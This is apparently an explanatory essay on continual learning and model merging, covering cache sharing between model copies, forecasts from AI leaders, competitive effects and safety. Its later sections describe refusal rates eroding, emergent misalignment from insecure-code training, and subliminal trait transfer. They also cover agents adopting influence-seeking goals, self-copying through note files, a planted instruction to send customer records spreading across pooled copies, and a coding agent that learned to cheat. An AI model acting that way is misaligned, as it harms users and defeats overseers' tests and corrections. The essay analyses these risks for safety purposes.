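With DiLoCo, merging does as well as training one model on all the copies' records, up to the sizes its developers have tried, but those learners merge constantly. There is less evidence about specialists that merge once, at the end. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) merges five specialist language models and uses as a reference Tulu-3-8B, a model trained on many kinds of task together. The coding specialist solved 78.8% of a standard set of programming problems, more than any other specialist, but the Tulu model did considerably better. The merge therefore starts from a coder that is already behind the jointly trained model, and combining it with four models that can hardly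 program is unlikely to close the gap. One comparison on one subject doesn't settle the matter, but the result fits the example of the two weights. Joint training uses both firms' records at once and can search for weights that suit both, while nothing in the training of separate copies keeps their changes from conflicting.

### Modules, taught outputs and pooled records

Copies can avoid collisions by never changing the same weights. In 2023, researchers at the University of Southern California, Intel Labs and a Chinese institute presented SKILL (Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning), which is described in Communications of the ACM. Every agent has the same fixed image-recognition network. To learn a new task, an agent adds output units and connects them to the features that the network already computes. It then sends the new units to the other agents, which attach them in the same place.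 The agents learned more than 100 tasks this way, covering 5,033 image categories, and learning sped up almost in proportion to the number of agents.

SKILL comes closer than any merge to Hinton's 10,000 copies that take 10,000 courses, because adding a module cannot erase another one. But it has limits that merging does not. An agent must work out which module an image needs, and the designers expect this to become the obstacle beyond about 500 tasks. Each module can use only the features in the fixed network, so agents never improve the network they share. The best results in the table above come from a compromise in which the merged weights hold what the tasks have in common and a small module adds back what each task lost.

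Distillation does not need matching weights, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these contain more than the answer itself, showing, for example, that a dog looks more like a wolf than like a turtle. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a single word carries at most 17 bits, while the full list of probabilities is 100,000 numbers, though most are close to zero. A student model therefore gets much more from each answer than a human student would. However, *Modern GLOM* (2026) credits Hinton with the point that sharing weights has far higher bandwidth than distillation.

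To combine what the copies at the two firms learned, a developer could have each copy answer questions about its own firm's tables and train a third copy on the probabilities they output. If each question makes clear which firm it concerns, the third copy can learn both rules for negative prices, whichever weights the first two use for them. But it learns only what the questions bring out. A developer who doesn't know that a copy has learned something about negative prices won't think to ask about them, whereas a merge includes every weight change, whether or not the developer knows what was learned.

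The simplest alternative to merging is to train one model on the pooled records of all the copies' work, as Cursor does. A day's records from a thousand copies come to less than a gigabyte of text, a tiny fraction of the size of a thousand sets of weights. If a developer changes the architecture, the records remain useful but old task vectors don't. However, merging lets the owners keep their records private, and it lets many computers that are far apart share the work of training.

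### Exchanging internal states

Patel expects copies to exchange internal states, which come in two main forms. Activations are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The key-value cache is the model's working memory of the text it has read, which it consults each time it writes a word. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need some translation.

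Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* with two copies of a model that has 1.5 billion weights. One copy read a passage. The other read the same passage with the answer to a question blanked out, and got 18% of the questions right. When it could also use the first copy's cache, it got 55.5% right with no training, and 69.5% after Deng and colleagues trained a small adapter. A copy that read the full passage got 66.5%, and the test was too small to distinguish that from 69.5%.

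The method works only between near-identical models. With a sender from another model family, the receiver did no better than with a cache that lacked the answer. Even within a family, a small difference was enough to make the method fail. On a scale where 1 means that two caches point in exactly the same direction, the adapter still worked for a sender at 0.9994 but had stopped working by 0.9933. Copies that each kept learning in their own weights might soon be unable to read one another's caches. If so, a provider that both shared caches and merged weights would have to merge often enough to keep the caches compatible.

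The contents of a shared cache matter most when the receiving copy lacks the information in it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave one copy four made-up pairings of nonsense words and asked another a multiple-choice question about them. With the first copy's cache, the second answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With the cache of a copy that had read irrelevant pairings, it got 23–25%, about what guessing would give. On standard mathematics and science questions, which the second copy could try to solve alone, the right cache and one from a different question gave scores within 2.8 points of each other. In a test on medical questions, wiping the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while swapping it for another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

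Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, got more mixed results with one of the same systems. On a set of hard mathematics problems, caches raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but 8.3 of those points remained when the cache came from a different problem. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on the cache being about the problem the model was solving. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, estimates that an internal message holds 1,000 to 10,000 times as much information as text. As with Hinton's trillion bits, these results show that a message can be very large and contain little that its reader needs.

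Results are mixed on whether internal messages work better than text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) reports improvements of up to 27% over written messages with less than a quarter of the computing. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which internal messages matched text but never exceeded it. Messages that need less computing would still help a large group, because teams of agents use so much of their computing on reading. But people can't read internal states without special tools, so a firm that found errors in its shared notes by reading them would lose that check.

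Copies don't learn by exchanging internal states, just as they don't learn by exchanging messages. A firm could save the caches from its best sessions and give them to new copies, so the new copies wouldn't have to read the same material. But those caches would depend on the exact weights that produced them, so a new release of the model could make them all useless, while written notes would still be usable.

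### Nothing to merge

Apply the formula for task arithmetic to the copies that companies run today. Their weights never change during use, so $\theta_k = \theta_0$ for every copy, every task vector is zero, and

$$\theta_0 + \lambda \sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_0) = \theta_0$$

If a thousand copies of a model worked in a thousand firms for a year without updating their weights, merging them would produce the same weights they started with. Hinton's argument is about copies that are still training. It applies to deployed copies only if each has first learned something in its weights, so merging can help copies share what they learn but can't replace the learning.

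The copies would have to train on their own work without forgetting what they already knew, which is difficult, and merge often enough to stay close to one another. Between merges, the provider would be running a thousand different versions that nobody had tested. It could avoid this by having each copy calculate its change without applying it, then testing the merged version before anyone used it. But if customers are willing to share their records, the provider could get much the same result by training on those, without the risk that changes cancel each other out.

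Merging could still help customers who won't share their records. Ten hospitals could each train an adapter on their own agents' records, send only the adapters to the provider, and get back one that had learned from all ten. Wang and colleagues saw the gains level off at four to six adapters, so the ten hospitals would do better to merge every few days than once a year, when their copies would have become more different.

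## When shared learning might arrive, and what it would change for power and safety

No company is known to run a large group of copies that learn different jobs and keep combining what they learn in one set of weights. People who build or study AI have estimated that this is anywhere from about a year to several decades away.

### Forecasts from one year to several decades

The most optimistic forecasts came from Anthropic. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

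On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said he thinks existing methods provide most of what is needed. In his view, training on many kinds of task gives a model skills that a person would have to learn at work, and in-context learning adds more for as long as the context lasts. He thought these two methods might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, and was at least 95% confident it would happen within ten.

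He mentioned longer contexts as one route, and he considers lengthening them an engineering problem. At 200,000 tokens a day, one copy's work over six months comes to about 25 million tokens, more than twelve times what the largest contexts hold.

Amodei also doubted that the lack of continual learning holds back coding agents. He said customers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the company's code. Patel replied that code is unusual because the repository already records much of what a new programmer has to learn. The experiments with written notes suggest that both are partly right. Notes worked well for facts and procedures, which a repository also holds, but nobody has shown that they work for an editor's taste.

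In June 2025, Patel put even odds on an AI being able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He saw no obvious way to fit online training into present models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gave a further reason to doubt that such learning was close. Laboratories were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments that teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this spending would be wasted if AI models were about to learn such things at work. He accepted that it may be more efficient to teach a common tool like a browser once than to have every customer's copies learn it again, but thought that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they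 would call continual learning, but expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix everything that stops agents from working like employees, including their lack of continual learning. He was speaking on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *AGI is still a decade away*, and said the estimate rested on intuition, after 15 years of watching how predictions about AI turned out. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, calculated that Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token of training text. For each token it reads in its context, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something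 read a year ago. The calculation exaggerates the gap, since a token of text carries only a few bits of information however much storage it takes up, but it does suggest why a day's experience loses detail on its way from the context to the weights.

The longest estimate comes from Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026). In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, they write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. Their standard is a child, who chooses what to pay attention to, switches between watching and trying, and notices when something isn't working. They propose building a controller that does the same for an AI system. To find a good one, a developer would run many versions through a simulated lifetime of learning and keep the best, much as evolution did. Each lifetime gives the search only one data point,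 so it would take millions of lifetimes. Their estimate is therefore for a harder kind of learning than Amodei's or Patel's. Copies that run a furniture firm need to remember the firm's business, and they can do that without learning to speak from scratch.

Some specialists think forgetting is a smaller obstacle than this suggests. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in this, since he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. He also disagrees with Amodei about whether models need to keep learning. He and Javed think the world is so much more complicated than any model of it that the model has to keep changing.

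### Douglas's forecast for 2026

Some of the hope for 2026 came from Nested Learning, a design that Google published in November 2025. Part of the network changes quickly when something new happens, while another part changes slowly to protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and according to the publication Transformer, Google didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted that it was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably made models "forget a little bit less".

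By late November 2026, published results had not supported Douglas's forecast. Cursor's live training of its coding agent brought gains of only 2 or 3%, and online training clearly beat reading past examples in just one of two studies. Note-taking improved most, as the scores on Epoch AI's board game showed. This fits the more modest forecast in *When Memories Get Good*, which expects better notes and longer contexts to make a plain form of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". A group of copies would still have to spend effort choosing and reading notes, though anyone who cares only about usefulness might find that solution satisfying. Laboratories may also have better methods that they have not released.

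### From pooling to superintelligence

Patel's forecasts are cautious, but he expects continual learning to have drastic effects once it works. Copies working across the economy would each learn a different job and combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks such an AI "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without further progress in algorithms.

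The claim is mainly about breadth. Somebody in the economy can already do each job, so a model that did every job as well as an average worker would not be far ahead of the economy as a whole. It would gain more from combining skills that different people now have, and from bringing every copy up to the level of the best workers. Patel points out that the very best white-collar workers contribute a disproportionate share, and he expects an explosive effect once models match them.

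This can happen quickly only if what a copy learns in one job helps copies in other jobs, and Patel's own case for continual learning makes that doubtful. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to set up the training again for every laboratory and every small task. If he is right, a copy's lessons will be least useful to other copies in the jobs where it most needs to learn.

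Copies might still get better at learning itself, so that learning to work in the thousandth laboratory took much less time than in the first. There is little evidence for this so far, since written notes from other tasks helped agents only a little. Training the weights may transfer more between tasks, since broad training already lets models handle unfamiliar ones.

Pooling also has to be cheap. Patel, drawing on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, describes specialised agents that would go out and work, then return what they had learned to a central model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation. A million copies that each produced 200,000 tokens a day would produce 200 billion a day, and in 75 days they would match the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training data. A company that can run a million copies can probably afford to train on that much text. It would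 have more trouble finding the parts worth learning and keeping one firm's lessons from spoiling another's, and then it would have to test the result.

How fast copies can learn a skill together will probably depend on how quickly they get feedback, because each round of trial and correction has to wait for the result of the last. Suppose a skill takes 20 rounds to learn. The copies could learn it in a little over three hours if each round is a ten-minute software test, in 20 months if it is a month of sales, and in 20 years if it is an annual harvest. A very large group can sometimes skip rounds by trying everything at once. Twenty yes-or-no choices make about a million combinations, so about a million copies could test one combination each in a single season. But they would need a million fields, they would have to know in advance which 20 choices matter, and the weather would have to affect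 every field alike.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar answer when Patel asked him about the idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Sutskever thinks of a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns each job by doing it, so he expects learning after release to be essential. He thought economic growth would probably be rapid once such systems spread, but he would not say how rapid. He reasoned that the workers would be very efficient, but the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

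Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. Laboratories want to release each advance as soon as they can, so the public should see "a broken early version" first. Cursor's agent, which learned to cheat as well as to code better, was arguably such a version. In December he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and has improved since.

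If he is right about this, a fast takeoff through pooling is less likely, because firms will already have made the easy gains before copies learn as well as people. There could still be little warning, since the board-game scores went from showing no learning to showing clear learning in about three months. Getting from there to copies that can learn most office jobs might also take less time than the history of in-context learning suggests.

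### Whether the leader would pull away

Pooling experience could give an advantage to the developer with the most copies at work, because more copies bring in more experience, which makes the model better and attracts more customers. On the learning curve used earlier, a developer with ten times its rival's experience does the same task for 52% less, provided that experience from work far outweighs experience from training. If the lower cost wins customers from the rival, the gap in experience grows.

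Patel doubts that this would produce a runaway leader. The three biggest laboratories kept overtaking one another even though people expected earlier feedback loops, such as the data that chatbots collect from their users, to lock in an advantage. He suspects that rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between companies reduce any company's lead. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he questions whether the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

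The learning curve partly supports his view. Each extra copy adds less than the one before, but going from a thousand copies to a million still cuts the cost by about 89%, the same proportion as going from one to a thousand. It is unknown whether real work follows such a curve that far, though he would not be surprised to find a power law in the number of copies.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a lead can build up slowly. He estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and that the advantage had only just become large enough to matter. This lead comes from using AI to build AI, which doesn't require any copy to learn on the job. But pooling what copies learn would probably add to it, because a laboratory can learn most easily from its own agents. It owns their records, can train on them without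 anyone's permission, and can run tests quickly.

A rival can use distillation to recover some of what a leader's model has learned. It pays for access, asks the model questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes much less time than sending its own copies out to learn from work, but the rival would miss any lesson it didn't think to ask about. Companies usually forbid customers to distill their models, but Amodei admits that Anthropic is "not perfectly good" at keeping competitors from using its models internally.

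Imitating the method is easier still. Patel expects anyone who plays with a new learning feature to see soon how it works. But a rival that copies the method still lacks the experience the leader has already collected, and the value of that experience depends on how long its lessons stay true. Suppose a rival starts three years after the leader, with as many copies, and has now worked for one year. If lessons never go out of date, the leader has four times the experience, and the rival's tasks cost 56% more. If half of all lessons go out of date every six months, most of the leader's early experience is now worthless. The rival has three-quarters as much useful experience, and its tasks cost only about 10% more. Pooling should therefore give a much more lasting lead in subjects that change slowly, such as how to run a chemical plant safely, than in sales or computer security.

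Customers can also slow down a leading developer. A bank that worries about its records reaching competitors may choose a developer that promises not to pool them, so the largest developer may not have the best data. The bank might then become tied to the developer it chose, because changing provider after its copies have spent three years learning its business could mean starting again. If the copies kept what they learned in written notes, the bank could take most of that knowledge with it, because any model can read notes, whereas an adapter works only with the weights it was made for. Whether customers or developers end up with the power may depend on which method becomes more common.

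Sutskever's best guess was that several very powerful AIs would appear at about the same time, but he still worried about the result. "The whole problem is the power", he said. He thought it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he did not know how.

### Tests that stop describing the model

Developers currently do safety training and testing last, just before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a last-mover advantage, which developers would lose if models kept learning after release. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference talk, the problem affects both tests and methods of training models to behave well.

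In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a programming assistant called CodeBot passes its tests and is then used for six months. Security researchers discuss software weaknesses with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns how to exploit those weaknesses, although nobody meant to teach it that. In another scenario, the refusals it showed in testing gradually weaken.

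Small changes can add up without any test catching them. Suppose that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and that each update lowers its refusal rate by a thousandth of its value. On a test of 1,000 requests, each new version answers about one more than the version before, which looks like chance. After 1,750 updates, roughly a year at one every five hours, the model refuses only

$$0.99 \times 0.999^{1750} \approx 17\%$$

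of them. A developer that compares each version with the last one would approve every step. One that compares each version with the original release would notice within a few weeks. The steady slide is an assumption, and real updates would push the rate up as well as down, but the remedy costs little.

Notes can cause drift as well. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, defines it as the expected difference between how an agent would act before and after a change to its memory:

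$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(\pi_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid q),\, \pi_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid q)\big)\right]$$

Here q is a request that the agent could already handle, π gives the probability of each possible response, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the furniture firm's agent shortens its notes and drops the words "in the older table" from the rule about warehouse codes. Its answers about the newer table then go wrong, while those about the older table stay the same. Inhar argues that keeping a separate store for each subject would limit the damage, because a change would affect only the requests that use that store. This is a position paper, and experiments would be needed to measure how large the drift is in practice.

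Continual learning also makes it harder to test a model before release. Developers can now put a model through thousands of invented situations, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent with months of memories may act differently because of a chain of events in them, which is hard to fake convincingly. Developers also leave some dangerous material out of the training data, and a model that learns while it works could find it later. A malicious user could even feed the model this material piece by piece, so that no single piece looked alarming.

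### Narrow lessons with wide effects

A model that trains on its work will learn whatever behavior that work rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people becoming less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without leaving signs that an AI had written it.

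Such training can change behaviour far beyond the task, an effect called emergent misalignment. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't tell them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the examples were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code. But all 6,000 examples were bad, and a few dishonest sessions among millions of honest ones would presumably have much less effect.

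Filtering the training data might not remove such traits. In a July 2025 experiment on subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences that broke the format and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins.

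Copies of one model meet that condition. If one copy picks up a bad tendency and a developer trains the shared weights on its output, the other copies might acquire the tendency from text that looks harmless. A rival developer that distils the leader's model into its own would be largely protected from this, because its model started from different weights.

An agent might also change its own goals by thinking about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest, finds that these goals conflict, and decides that one comes first. Today the agent loses that conclusion when the session ends. An agent with a lasting memory could keep it, and if other copies shared that memory, they would start from the same conclusion. Goals that involve gaining influence have a particular advantage in spreading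 this way, since they give the agent a reason to pass them on.

Notes are easier to check than weights, but they are dangerous in another way, because an agent whose whole personality is stored in a few text files can copy itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights.

### One bad lesson, or one correction, in every copy

Pooling would spread a planted lesson as quickly as an out-of-date note and expose each copy to lessons it would almost never meet by itself. Suppose one session in a million meets a planted lesson that gets past every filter, such as an instruction on a web page to send customer records to a certain address. A copy that starts ten sessions a day would meet one about every 270 years. A thousand such copies would meet one every 100 days, and if they pooled what they learned, all of them could be following the instruction by the next update.

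Corrections spread just as fast, whereas a company has to retrain its human staff one by one to fix a bad habit. A correction can also improve behaviour beyond the examples used to train it. In a June 2025 follow-up on emergent misalignment, OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model's good behaviour. Developers could include some of this training in every update.

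However, a bad lesson can spread before its correction does, because the system shares lessons automatically, while a correction has to wait until somebody notices the problem. A developer can limit the spread by giving each new lesson to a few copies first. Suppose a thousand copies run 20,000 sessions in two days. If ten of them try a bad lesson for those two days, it affects 200 sessions. The delay loses less than 1% of the value of lessons with a half-life of six months, and about 5% if the half-life is one month. The developer would have to choose between speed and safety only when lessons go out of date within days, as they can during a cyberattack.

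A two-day trial catches a lesson that breaks something, but it would probably miss a slow change in the model's values or a habit that shows up only in rare situations. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as a tension between adaptability and controllability, and suggest that developers audit the part of a system that controls what it learns and keep the ability to overrule it. That would be easier with a single controller than with several learning systems side by side, where, Liu told Transformer, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes" when something goes wrong.
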